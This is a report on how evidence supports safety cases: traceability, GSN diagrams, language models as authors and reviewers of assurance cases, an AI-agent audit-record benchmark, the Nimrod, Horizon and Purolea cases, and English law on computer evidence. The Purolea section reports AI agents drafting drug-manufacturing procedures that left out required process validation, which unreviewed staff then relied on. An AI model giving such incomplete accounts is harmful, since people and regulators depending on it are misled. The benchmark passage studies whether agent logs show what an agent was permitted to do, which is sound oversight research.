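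This is a correlation, so the conclusion goes further than the data. Nobody assigned links to components at random, and a careful team may both keep its links complete and write better code. A made-up example shows how this can mislead. Suppose a careful team and a hurried team each write 100 components, and that 10% of the careful team's components and 40% of the hurried team's are defective, whether or not their links are complete.

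| | Careful team | Hurried team | Both teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete links | 8 of 80 defective | 8 of 20 defective | 16 of 100 defective |
| Incomplete links | 2 of 20 defective | 32 of 80 defective | 34 of 100 defective |

Complete links have no effect in this example, but a reader who saw only the last column would think they halve the defect rate. Rempel and Mäder's result still has some value because it comes from real projects and points in the same direction as the experiment with 71 people, though it would be much weaker on its own. A company that fills in its missing links a week before an inspection has no reason to expect fewer defects from doing so.

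### Diagrams compared with text and tables

The obvious way to test GSN is to give some reviewers a safety argument as a diagram and others the same argument as prose, then count the flaws each group finds. Such experiments are scarce, although GSN is more than thirty years old. Most of the available evidence comes from studies of slightly different questions.

Greenwell, Holloway and Knight, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, found a significant number of fallacies, with common themes, in three industrial safety cases. They drew up a list of types to help safety-case authors avoid them and regulators find them. In the vial case, a fallacy might be to argue that the classifier catches glass because no hospital has reported any, when hospitals may not have looked. The study shows that flawed arguments get into real safety cases, but it was a case study without a comparison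 group, so it can't show whether a diagram makes fallacies easier or harder to find.

Hobbs ran an experiment on whether notation influences the structure of an argument. That question matters to the person who writes a safety case, but a reviewer needs to know whether the notation helps to expose a weak step. A different structure does not necessarily make an argument easier to criticise.

In a working paper of preliminary ideas, Holloway suggested that some readers would do better without graphics, and sketched five ways of writing a safety case as text for people who prefer words. The hypothesis is reasonable, and a company could test it cheaply by giving its reviewers a small argument both as a diagram and as text.

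The closest experimental evidence comes from security engineering, where analysts also choose between pictures and text. Volden-Freberg and Erdogan (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk Models*, gave two groups diagrams of how the parts of a system exchange messages, with notes about security risks shown graphically for one group and as text for the other. Both groups understood the diagrams equally well, but the group with graphical notes took 23% less time per task.

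Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi cite experiments in which master's students understood security risks better from a table than from a diagram made of icons. They then investigated whether text labels and a plainer style of diagram would make graphics easier to understand. GSN diagrams already have full sentences in their boxes, so the result for icons may not apply to them.

These findings are compatible if the best format depends on the question. A table is good for looking something up, such as which test covers R-12. A diagram should be better for tracing dependencies, such as finding everything that fails if assumption A2 is false. This explanation is plausible, but neither experiment tested it.

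Both experiments also measured comprehension, which is only the first step in a review. A reader can understand that A2 assumes the test vials resemble defective vials from the line, and answer every question about it correctly, without ever asking whether the assumption is true. A diagram that is quick to read could make that omission more likely, because the reader finishes sooner and finds nothing unclear.

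### Language models as authors of safety cases

Early studies of AI-written safety cases used GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The mistakes in their methods still matter because newer studies could repeat them.

Sivakumar (2024), in *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, first asked GPT-4 19 questions about the rules of GSN. Sivakumar then had the model write safety cases and compared them with three published ones, for an X-ray system, a machine-learning component and a car's lane management system. GPT-4's versions were moderately accurate and very similar in meaning to the published cases.

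Similarity is a poor measure of safety, though. One of Sivakumar's measures was cosine similarity, which turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the two lists. In the simplest version, the numbers are word counts. Take these two requirements:

- The classifier rejects vials with glass particles of 0.2 mm or more
- The classifier rejects vials with glass particles of 2 mm or more

Each has 12 different words, and they share 11 of them. Their cosine similarity is

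11 ÷ (√12 × √12) = 11 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.92

on a scale where 1 means identical. The second requirement would let a classifier miss particles ten times as large as those in the first, yet the score barely falls. More advanced versions compare meanings instead of words, but a wrong number can still look like a small difference to them. A good rewording of the correct requirement could easily get a lower score than the dangerous one.

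A published safety case is also an imperfect answer key. It may contain fallacies, as did the three industrial cases that Greenwell and colleagues examined, and a model that reproduced those fallacies would score well. The model may also have seen the case during training, so a high score would not predict how well it could argue about a new inspection station.

Later studies mostly continued to use GPT models. According to Yu and colleagues, one team had GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o fill in argument patterns, then turned the method into an online tool. Others used GPT models to suggest defeaters. Yu and colleagues also cite a critical review from 2025 by Graydon and Lehman, who concluded that more research was needed to establish whether language models can do this work at all. A company that wants to use a current model will have to test it on the company's own arguments, after planting a known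 number of errors in them.

### Language models as reviewers

Yu and colleagues tested language models as reviewers of assurance cases. They took four published cases from medicine, the car industry and computing, all originally in GSN, and converted them into structured text. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash then reviewed each case against each of four criteria, with three styles of instruction and five runs of each combination, for a total of 960 reviews.

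The models also rated the cases from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). Their average ratings were all between 2.5 and 3.75, but they agreed with each other only about as often as chance would predict. Yu and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict. It ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 and was negative in nine of twelve comparisons. A company that used one of these models to accept or reject safety cases might have got a different answer from another model.

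One of the researchers scored all the reviews from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for how informative, coherent and useful they were. DeepSeek-R1 did best overall. The table shows its average scores when it had step-by-step instructions and an example of a finished review.

| What the model had to check | Informative | Coherent | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the evidence relates to the main claim | 1.30 | 1.95 | 2.80 |
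| Whether the argument follows the rules of GSN | 1.30 | 1.50 | 1.90 |
| Whether the argument is complete and clear | 1.25 | 2.10 | 3.00 |
| Whether the reasoning is strong enough | 1.10 | 2.15 | 3.00 |

The last row matters most for safety. DeepSeek-R1's criticism of the reasoning was its most informative work, but that criticism and its comments on clarity were its least useful. Its objections were detailed but often of limited help, and a busy reviewer could easily mistake the detail for insight.

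The models were unreliable even when checking arguments against the rules of GSN. A safety case for a painkiller pump used five labels more than once. In one review, GPT-4.1 found all five. Gemini 2.0 Flash confused the two goals labelled G3 and reported that both lacked evidence, although only one did. All four models sometimes overlooked undeveloped goals. A short program could list every such goal without error, so it makes little sense to use a language model to find them.

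The models also criticised arguments for relying on outside documents that the models had not received. The same would happen on the vial line if a model received the diagram but not the test report. It might object that the evidence for G4 is missing, when the report is in the company's document system and the real problem is on the report's page 12.

Yu and colleagues did not plant flaws in the arguments or compare the models with human reviewers, so we can't tell from the scores what share of serious flaws a model finds, or whether a person would find more. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones probably do better. But the gap between how informative and how useful the reviews are may persist, because more fluent writing does not make objections more relevant.

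### Accepting a record because it exists

*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) is a benchmark built around the mistake of accepting an AI agent's records because there are so many, as a reviewer may be tempted to do. Each of its 64 synthetic cases contains the records of one decision by an agent and a question about that decision, such as who authorised it or which policy applied. The records come in eight types, including workflow graphs, signed delegation records and logs of blocked tool calls. Each type has one complete case and seven that are damaged in different ways.

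Solozobov applied simple rules to these cases to judge whether the records were sufficient. One rule accepts records that include any trace of the decision, another accepts those with a ledger entry, such as a signed or hash-chained record, and another accepts those that contain anything in a valid format. A rule "overclaims" when it accepts records that lack information needed to answer the question. The table shows how many of the eight cases in each row led to an overclaim.

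| State of the records | Trace rule | Ledger rule | Format rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No evidence of who delegated the decision | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| No evidence of the policy | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Conflicting identities | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| No model or prompt version | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Only the final action left | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Some links between records missing | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Only documents written afterwards | 0 | 0 | 8 |
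| Total overclaims out of 64 | 48 (75%) | 32 (50%) | 48 (75%) |

The policy row is the most relevant to audit trails, because a hash-chained log can be intact and still omit the policy under which the agent acted. For example, the log could prove that the batch-report agent closed a deviation record but not show whether the company's procedure allowed it to.

Every entry in the table is either 0 or 8, so the type of record made no difference to these rules, and the 64 cases provide about as much information as eight. The overclaim rates also depend on how many cases Solozobov damaged. The trace rule accepted 48 of the 56 damaged cases, or 86%. If only one real record in 20 had damage of this kind, the rule would overclaim on about 4% of records. Solozobov says the benchmark doesn't estimate how common such gaps are in practice.

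Two stricter rules correctly accepted the eight complete cases and rejected the rest. One requires four kinds of document at once, including an audit trail and a provenance graph, and the other checks each record against the rules for its own type. Solozobov's own scorer, which assesses eight properties of each decision separately, also classified every case correctly. However, only 288 of its 512 individual judgements (56%) were right, and guessing at random between "sufficient" and "insufficient" would average 50%. It was least accurate, at 25%, in determining what action the agent had been allowed to take and what action it had taken.

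These results are a good reason not to accept a log merely because it exists, but they give little reason to replace a well-designed checklist with Solozobov's scorer, since the two gave identical verdicts on all 64 cases. No people or language models judged the cases, so nobody yet knows whether a trained inspector would accept the damaged records that the simple rules wrongly accepted.

### Where the experiments agree, and the missing one

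In the experiments with human participants, the most effective aids pointed people to the relevant material. Trace links helped developers find the right code, and slices helped inspectors find the right part of a design. Both groups worked faster and made fewer mistakes. The graphical notes in the security experiment also saved time but did not improve understanding.

In the experiments, language models' advice was most useful on whether an argument followed the rules of GSN, and simple automatic rules accepted well-formed records that could not be used to answer the question. A tidy record or diagram is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning behind it is sound.

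None of these studies compared how many planted safety flaws reviewers found in the same AI system with and without a safety-argument diagram. Briand and colleagues came closest, but their inspectors were students, the system was conventional, and the slices showed parts of a design instead of an argument. So far, the claim that diagrams help regulators judge AI rests on theory and on results from related tasks.

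In an experiment based on the vial classifier, researchers could prepare a complete set of evidence and plant known flaws in it. They could change 0.2 mm to 2 mm in R-12, take the test vials from the inspectors' reject bins, give all the defective vials grey stoppers, and have the test tool ignore "accept (late)". Experienced inspectors would then review the evidence in one of three forms.

| Group | What the inspectors receive |
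|---|---|
| Table | Test reports, logs and a traceability table |
| Prose | The same, plus the company's reasons and assumptions as text |
| Diagram | The same, plus those reasons and assumptions as a GSN diagram |

The prose group is essential because comparing it with the diagram group would isolate the effect of the drawing. If the diagram group beat the table group, the cause might be the added reasons rather than the drawing.

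The inspectors should also decide whether to approve the classifier. If Leveson is right about confirmation bias, a persuasive diagram could lead them to approve a flawed system more often, even if they found the same number of flaws. Some inspectors should receive evidence with no planted flaws, because an inspector who objects to everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

Finding enough inspectors would be the main difficulty. If half of the prose group notices a given flaw, the researchers would need about 60 inspectors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 74% at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a smaller but still useful rise to 60%, they would need about 385. Fewer would be enough if each inspector reviewed several systems in different forms. Language models could review the same evidence at little extra cost, and the planted flaws would provide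 the answer key that Yu and colleagues lacked.

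## What inspections, enforcement and public inquiries have found

Factory inspectors don't know how many flaws there are to find, as researchers do when they plant the flaws in an experiment, but they see records that people made under deadlines and relied on. Public inquiries go further and can spend years working out how a set of records misled everyone who used it.

Inspections, enforcement actions and inquiries reveal how records fail but little about how often. Inspectorates publish letters about companies that broke the rules, and rarely describe one whose audit trail caught a mistake in time. Inquiries usually follow disasters, so they leave out any accident that a traceability table prevented. Investigators also know the outcome, and a warning that seems obvious to them may have been one of hundreds at the time.

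### The Purolea letter

FDA inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, from 28 to 30 October 2025. FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April, describes insects, filth and leaves inside the plant, and a loading-bay door that exposed manufacturing to the outdoors. The company released products without testing them for microbes. It also relied on suppliers' certificates for its ingredients without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable.

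The owner told investigators that the company had used AI agents to help comply with FDA rules. The agents created drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records, which set out how to make and check each batch. The quality unit, the staff who must approve such documents, had not adequately reviewed them. It had also failed to ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before the company released the drugs.

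Investigators then found that Purolea had sold drugs without process validation, which 21 CFR 211.100 requires as proof that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. The owner replied that she had not known of the requirement because the AI agent "never told" her. Some later accounts print her reply as a direct quotation, but FDA only paraphrased it.

The legal basis for the finding on document review is 21 CFR 211.22(c). DLA Piper explains in *FDA Warning Letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) that this paragraph requires the quality unit to approve or reject every procedure and specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. The paragraph does not mention AI. Hubmayr likewise writes in *What You're Not Told by AI—and the Consequences*, on ISPE's blog, that FDA applied its existing standard instead of creating a new one.

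FDA faulted the company's human review and did not forbid the use of AI. In its letter, FDA accepts AI as "an aid in document creation" if the company checks that the documents are accurate and comply with the rules. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), also thought FDA objected to the missing review and not to the drafting. Richardson guessed the company had used an off-the-shelf commercial tool. The public can't check this because FDA blacked out the details of the agents.

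Several commentators called the letter a first, and DLA Piper describes it as the first time FDA cited a drug manufacturer for improper reliance on AI in meeting its GMP obligations. Adrien (2026), in *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI*, counts it as the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI. Both can be right, because earlier letters could mention AI for other reasons. Hubmayr, for example, lists one from February 2025 about AI-based devices on sale without the proper authorisation.

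Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time FDA sent the letter. ECA's *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter*, a summary for European manufacturers, concludes that the deficiencies therefore had no further consequences. That overlooks the drugs already on sale. FDA gave the company 15 working days to reply and asked it to:

- list the discontinued drugs and the last day of manufacture;
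- explain how it would verify that the products still on the market and in date met their specifications;
- confirm that it would act quickly, for example with a recall, if complaints or tests revealed poor quality;
- promise to notify FDA before making drugs again.

FDA advised Purolea to hire a qualified consultant to audit its whole operation if it resumes work. An authorised person in the quality unit must also review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent" that the company uses for GMP activities.

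The sensible reading of FDA's "any output" is that a person approves each document an AI drafts, and that companies validate a classifier rather than approve each of its verdicts. FDA was writing to a company whose AI agents drafted documents, and its examples are procedures and specifications. On the vial line, a classifier running at 300 vials a minute gives 432,000 verdicts a day, too many for people to approve individually. DLA Piper advises companies to have people approve all AI-generated outputs, which most production lines could not do.

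A review might not have helped Purolea. Richardson's explanation is that nobody at the company knew enough about GMP to recognise a mistake. If the owner had read and signed every AI-written procedure, the document system would have held a complete set of authentic approvals, but process validation would still have been missing. Hubmayr instead blames automation bias, the tendency to check a computer's output less carefully when it looks complete and professional. This is a real danger, but Richardson's explanation is simpler, and FDA's letter doesn't describe a reviewer who was misled by polished text.

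### Why audit-trail findings are hard to count

The Purolea letter does not mention audit trails, so it is not evidence of how often companies lack them, switch them off or fail to review them. FDA publishes yearly counts of inspection findings, but it sorts them by the regulation the investigator cited. An investigator can cite an audit-trail failure under Part 11, 21 CFR 211.68 (computer controls) or 21 CFR 211.194 (complete data in laboratory records). Counting only Part 11 citations would miss some failures, and counting everything under the other two rules would include faults unrelated to audit trails. To work out reliably what share of findings involve audit trails, someone has to read and classify each finding.

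Warning letters are easier to read but a much more selective sample. Suppose an agency inspects 1,000 plants, sends warning letters to 40 of them, and criticises audit trails in 24 of the letters. An article could accurately report that 60% of the letters criticised audit trails, but those letters went to only 2.4% of the inspected plants. Neither figure gives the rate of audit-trail failures across the industry, because the agency chooses many inspections by risk and deals with milder failures without a warning letter.

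A single percentage would also combine failures that have different consequences. If the software never had an audit trail, nobody can reconstruct the old values. If someone switched the trail off for an hour, the gap is a reason to investigate that hour. If the trail was on but nobody read it, the company can still review it late, so this is the only one of the three failures that is easy to repair. The draft Annex 11 clauses on audit trails address all three.

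Missing audit trails also make other violations harder to prove. RAPS's *FDA cites Amazon and others for selling unapproved drugs* reports that FDA has warned drugmakers over failures that included falsified laboratory test data. An inspector can often prove falsification by comparing an original result with the one that replaced it. If a plant keeps no original results, the inspector may be able to prove only that the records are inadequate, so a company with worse records could receive a milder-sounding finding.

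### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known official criticism of a safety case is the Nimrod Review, published in October 2009 after an independent inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister. It examined the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, minutes after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. The review concluded that escaping fuel had most probably ignited on a very hot air duct. The design had put fuel and the duct close together for decades.

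The safety case should have caught this. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, had prepared it for the Ministry of Defence in the years before the crash. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found failures in all three organisations involved:

- BAE Systems presented the work as complete although it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". It did not tell its customer how much was unfinished.
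- The ministry's project team gave the task to a relatively junior person without enough supervision, and did not check the reports carefully.
- QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without having properly checked the work.

Much of this happened because the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe after more than 30 years of flying. They therefore treated the safety case as a document that would confirm its safety, which is the confirmation bias that Leveson warns about. The bias also affected individual ratings. The safety case listed a fuel leak in the compartment where the fire probably started as improbable, although leaks were a familiar problem in the fleet.

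Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", so that writers would start from what could go wrong. He wanted them to be short, proportionate and easy to understand, and to be written by people who knew the aircraft instead of outside contractors. He also recommended an independent authority for military airworthiness, which the ministry set up in 2010. Shorter documents and in-house writers address the problem of unread reports. The independent authority matters more for countering the belief that the aircraft was safe anyway, since the people who know an aircraft best may believe this most strongly.

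*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a review of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, describes a later, similar mistake in civil aviation. Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 and argued to regulators that the subsystem's good performance in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. On the MAX-8, the subsystem differed in important ways that nobody had explained to the pilots, and fatal accidents followed. Even if the tanker's record was authentic, it was evidence about a different aircraft, just as a test on clear vials is evidence about a different product from amber ones.

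Kroll and colleagues group this with other effects of incentives, including the habit of doing risk management for its own sake. They see the same habit in AI companies that audit and document their models without asking how this makes anyone safer. The comparison is persuasive as a warning, but it rests on accident histories. Like the Nimrod Review, these are biased because they study disasters, so they cannot show how many companies benefit from the same paperwork.

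### Horizon, and why "usually reliable" is not enough

Records from a faulty computer system can also ruin the people they describe. From 1999, the UK Post Office installed Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system in its branches. It generally expected subpostmasters, who run local branches, to repay any shortfall that Horizon showed. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on the basis of Horizon evidence.

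In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in the Post Office's Horizon system could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had known about bugs and had not disclosed them. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

A system that is right nearly all the time can still be dangerous as evidence in court. In an invented example, 10,000 branches each balance their accounts once a month, and a bug creates a false shortfall in one balance in 10,000. That gives 120,000 balances and 12 false shortfalls a year. If there are also 48 real thefts a year, and prosecutors charge someone whenever the computer reports a shortfall, 12 of the 60 defendants, or 20%, are innocent. A 99.99% success rate across all balances is therefore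 little help to a jury judging one of the few that reach court.

Lord Beamish told the House of Lords in March 2026 that Capture, the Post Office system that preceded Horizon, depended on corrupted floppy disks and had a faulty program. The Post Office was then opposing the first appeal against a Capture conviction, which was on its way to the Court of Appeal (Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026)). The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters, with the Post Office's support. A review of those cases was still behind schedule in July, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

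### English law on computer evidence in 2026

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England and Wales to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on a document it had produced. Courts now presume that the computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, as the Ministry of Justice explained in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence on whether to change the law.

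This presumption is rebuttable, but the defendant may be unable to rebut it because the bug reports, access logs and source code belong to the organisation that runs the system. If an AI agent had edited the vial factory's batch records through an engineer's login, and prosecutors charged the engineer with falsifying them, the engineer would need the agent's logs, which the company holds, to raise a doubt.

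Stephen Mason, a barrister, has argued since 2010 that the presumption is false. *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (Mason, 2025) traces this work to *Job v Halifax*, a civil case in which he represented a bank customer and the presumption came up in closing speeches. Mayer Brown points out that no such presumption was introduced for civil proceedings after Parliament repealed the equivalent civil rule in 1995. Parties can still argue for one, but a company that expects to defend its records in a civil court should not assume that the court will presume either side's computer was working correctly.

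In 2026, members of the House of Lords tried to abolish the presumption through the Victims and Courts Bill. The minister, Baroness Levitt, accepted in February that the presumption can create "an enormous obstacle for defendants", but she thought the proposal too broad. Courts deal every day with text messages, emails, medical records and printouts from the driver licensing agency, and she argued that having to prove each computer worked could bring the courts to a standstill. She saw a stronger case for change where a conviction rests solely or mainly on computer evidence (Parallel Parliament).

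The amendment that Baroness Chakrabarti moved on 10 March would have removed the presumption but admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Most text messages would have been admitted without argument, so the fear of a standstill looks exaggerated. Citing a letter from the minister, Lord Arbuthnot added that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to pass formal tests. Courts in both countries still function with these requirements. He also understood that the minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, and Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment (Parallel Parliament).

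According to UK Parliament, the bill became the Victims and Courts Act 2026 without that clause. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee next changed the rules in June, through the *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October. Their explanatory note describes the changes part by part and includes none on computer evidence. The presumption therefore remained in place after both the act and those rule changes.

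A compromise between a blanket presumption and a blanket burden of proof may be possible. In the February debate, Lord Arbuthnot pointed to the Law Society's consultation response on a system of assurances, and Baroness Levitt replied that the government was evaluating such a system, according to Parallel Parliament. The system could require more assurance where a failure could do more harm, as FDA does for production software. It would also need rules on disclosure, because closer scrutiny doesn't help if the court never sees the error log. Many of the Horizon convictions might have collapsed even under the existing presumption if the Post Office had disclosed what it knew about the bugs.

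### What each tool would have shown

An audit trail, a traceability matrix and a safety-argument diagram would each have caught some of these failures. The table assumes that the organisation set up the tool competently and that somebody looked at it.

| Failure | Audit trail | Traceability matrix | Safety-argument diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purolea: no adequate review of AI-written procedures | Yes, if approvals are missing; no, if someone signed without reading | No, since the procedures exist and can be linked | Only if the argument includes a claim about review |
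| Purolea: no process validation | No, since nothing happened to record | Yes, if the rows come from the regulation | Only if the author knew to include it |
| Nimrod: 70% of hazards open or unclassified | No | Yes, as unfinished rows | Yes, as undeveloped goals |
| Nimrod: fuel leak rated "improbable" | No | No, since the row has a rating | Only if a reviewer asks what supports the rating |
| Boeing: evidence from a different aircraft | No | Only if links record the aircraft and configuration | Yes, if the context is stated and checked |
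| Horizon: remote changes to branch accounts | Yes, if each person has a separate account | No | No, unless remote access is a listed hazard |
| Horizon: bugs that created false shortfalls | Rarely, since the log may faithfully record a wrong total | Yes, if known bugs link to affected branches | Only if someone adds the bugs as defeaters |

Audit trails are better at revealing what people did than what they failed to do. Purolea's failure to validate its process left no deleted file or altered value for a reviewer to find. A traceability matrix can reveal missing work, but only if the requirements it lists come from a source other than the people or software being checked. If Purolea had asked its AI agent to list the legal requirements and then trace each one to a procedure, the agent could have left out process validation again, and the matrix would still have shown 100% coverage.

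An audit trail could also have made the Horizon cases worse. Suppose a bug doubles a deposit of £1,000 in a branch's records, and the software logs the new balance with the subpostmaster's name, the date and the time. A hash chain would prove that nobody had altered the entry since. To a court that presumes the computer was working, this would look like stronger evidence against the subpostmaster, even though the bug would produce the same record. Finding the error requires comparing the entry with something outside the system, such as the cash deliveries or the customer's receipt.

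The same problem can arise inside the justice system. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* mentions a bug in the courts service's software that lost or overwrote evidence, or made it appear lost. Staff could have restored an overwritten document if an audit trail had kept the old version. If the document was only hidden from view, the trail would have recorded no change, and someone would have had to notice that the document was missing from the screen.

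Even a simple matrix would have shown that work on the Nimrod safety case was unfinished, because only about 30% of the hazards had been closed. BAE Systems already had that information, but the people who approved the safety case either did not ask for it or did not read far enough to find it. The vial manufacturer could guard against this by putting the number of open hazards, untested requirements and known software faults above the signature on the page that the quality unit signs to approve the classifier.

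## Safety cases for working AI systems and surveys of practitioners

Three published assurance cases for AI systems are unfinished, but they mark what is missing, so they are a useful guide to which evidence is hardest to get. BAE Systems, by contrast, presented an unfinished safety case for the Nimrod aircraft as complete.

*Perspectives on Assurance Case Development for Retinal Disease Diagnosis Using Deep Learning* (Picardi and Habli, 2019) presents a safety case for a system that reads eye scans and recommends how urgently a patient needs a specialist. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) covers software that helps pathologists in an NHS hospital find and grade cancer in biopsies. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case still being built for a "digital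 twin" of UK airspace, a simulation fed with real flight data in which developers train and test AI air traffic controllers.

| | Eye scans | Prostate biopsies | UK airspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The system makes readable tissue maps and matches or beats experts | The hospital has enough controls on the risks of using the software | The simulation is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses |
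| Evidence | Results that the developers had already published | A hazard analysis at one hospital | Worked examples for two of the many sub-claims |
| Main gaps | Whether clinicians find the maps useful; patient safety | Evidence for all five of the lowest-level claims | Some pass marks; safety, which is outside the claim |
| Authors | Two researchers at the University of York | York, the hospital and the manufacturer | The Alan Turing Institute and NATS, which runs UK air traffic control |
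| Did a regulator rely on it? | No sign of it | No sign of it; the product already had approvals | No; the authors do not yet claim that the twin is assured |

### Good results that leave gaps in the argument

For the eye-scan system, Picardi and Habli used only the results of the developers' 2018 study at Moorfields Eye Hospital. That study compared the system with four retina specialists and four optometrists, who had 3 to 21 years of experience. When both the system and the experts used only the scans, the system matched the two best specialists and outperformed the other six experts. The experts improved when they could also use photographs of the eye and clinical notes, but the system still matched the best five and outperformed the other three.

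These accuracy results are strong, but the diagram makes it easier to see what they don't cover. One neural network turns the scan into a map of the tissue, and a second uses the map to recommend a referral. Clinicians can look at the map, but the study had not established whether it helps them, so Picardi and Habli marked that claim as undeveloped. The map also doesn't show how the second network uses it to arrive at a recommendation of "urgent".

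In the diagram, the evidence that the maps do not depend on which of two scanners took the image is weaker than it looks. That evidence is the system's area under the curve (AUC) for recognising urgent referrals, which was 99.21% on one scanner and 99.93% on the other. AUC is the chance that a system ranks a randomly chosen urgent patient above a randomly chosen non-urgent one. It therefore measures how well the system ranks patients by urgency, and a map could contain errors that do not change how urgent the patient looks.

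Picardi and Habli acknowledge that their case does not directly address patient safety, and they ask whether matching human experts is an acceptable argument for safety. It probably isn't acceptable on its own, because a system could equal the experts' overall score and still miss a rare disease that they would all recognise.

The airspace case has a different weakness, in that some of its tests are impossible to fail. Keane and colleagues drew it with the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance platform, an open-source tool based on GSN and meant partly for researchers who don't usually write assurance cases. The argument's four branches cover the flight data, the virtual airspace, the predicted flight paths and the connection to AI agents. Each branch depends on the one before, because even a perfect replay of the flight data will be wrong if the data are wrong.

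One of the two worked examples has a clear pass mark. The twin uses GPT-5 to write traffic scenarios on request, and the scenarios must match the request on every benchmark, such as the number of aircraft. GPT-5 achieved this after receiving feedback on its mistakes. Keane and colleagues seem to have chosen the 100% mark partly because they had seen that models could reach it. An acceptance criterion should be set before the results are known, but this does no harm here because no pass mark could be stricter.

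The other example, which compares simulated and real descents of Boeing 737-800s, has no pass mark. When each set of descents is sorted from shortest to longest and the two are compared in order, the simulated and real descent times differ by about 32 seconds on average, or more than five radar updates. Keane and colleagues argue that a sensible threshold would depend on the aircraft type and the amount of data. For now they check whether the two distributions look similar and whether the model is improving. This is reasonable during development, but a reader can't tell whether 32 seconds is good enough.

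Keane and colleagues claim accuracy rather than safety for the twin because it is used to train AI agents and controls no real aircraft. Its errors could still affect real aircraft later through those agents. The twin cannot yet simulate holding patterns, and it treats an instruction to fly faster than a given speed as an instruction to fly at exactly that speed. A future safety case for one of the agents would have to account for both limitations. Keane and colleagues also question whether anyone can assure the twin separately from the agents.

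### Hazards that only the hospital could find

The prostate case is the closest of the three to what a medical device maker would need. The software, Paige Prostate Suite, highlights suspicious tissue on digital slides and grades any cancer it finds. The FDA had approved the detection module as a check for pathologists to use after making their own diagnosis, and both the detection and grading modules had the marks needed for sale in the UK and Europe. Jia and colleagues therefore asked what could still go wrong in this hospital.

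They mapped the route of a biopsy from the patient to the final report. At each step they considered what would happen if the software's output was missing, unwanted, late or wrong, and identified eight hazards. They also looked for technical causes. The hospital did not want the software to have patients' identities, so its systems removed them before sending the slides. As a result, a result could come back attached to the wrong patient. To address this, the hospital's IT specialists created a unique link for each patient's results. The manufacturer could hardly have tested for such mismatches in advance, because each of the three hospitals in the project connected the software differently.

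The diagram ends in five lowest-level claims, for example that the unique link prevents mix-ups, and all five are still undeveloped. The hospital's safety team and the wider study were supposed to supply the evidence. The published case is therefore a good plan for what evidence to collect, but it is not enough to approve the software.

A team of clinicians, safety engineers and AI specialists rated each hazard by judgement, and two of the ratings are questionable. They gave a missed cancer a low probability and the highest severity, "death or permanent harm", which the rating scheme combines into a "moderate" risk. But the scheme describes a moderate risk as one where non-serious injury is possible, so a manager who read only the combined rating would underestimate how severe the harm could be.

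Jia and colleagues gave the lowest severity rating to cases where the software correctly reports cancer on a slide but marks a healthy spot, because pathologists at the hospital had found the cancer anyway. In an earlier study, however, one pathologist changed a correct diagnosis of cancer to benign after the software marked the wrong place. The product has since gained an overlay that highlights all the suspicious tissue, so the low rating may be right. But the rating is based on a short period without harm, and Jia and colleagues accept that they would have to revise it if pathologists began to search the slides less carefully.

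One author worked for Paige when the paper came out, and another had worked there during the project. These ties probably helped the team compare its list of hazards with the manufacturer's, but they are also a reason to want an independent reviewer.

### What the hospitals learned from using the software

Jia and colleagues listed the lack of operating data as a limitation. A year later, *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) reported some from the project's three hospitals. The study covered 1,613 cases, and pathologists used the software in 1,049 of them.

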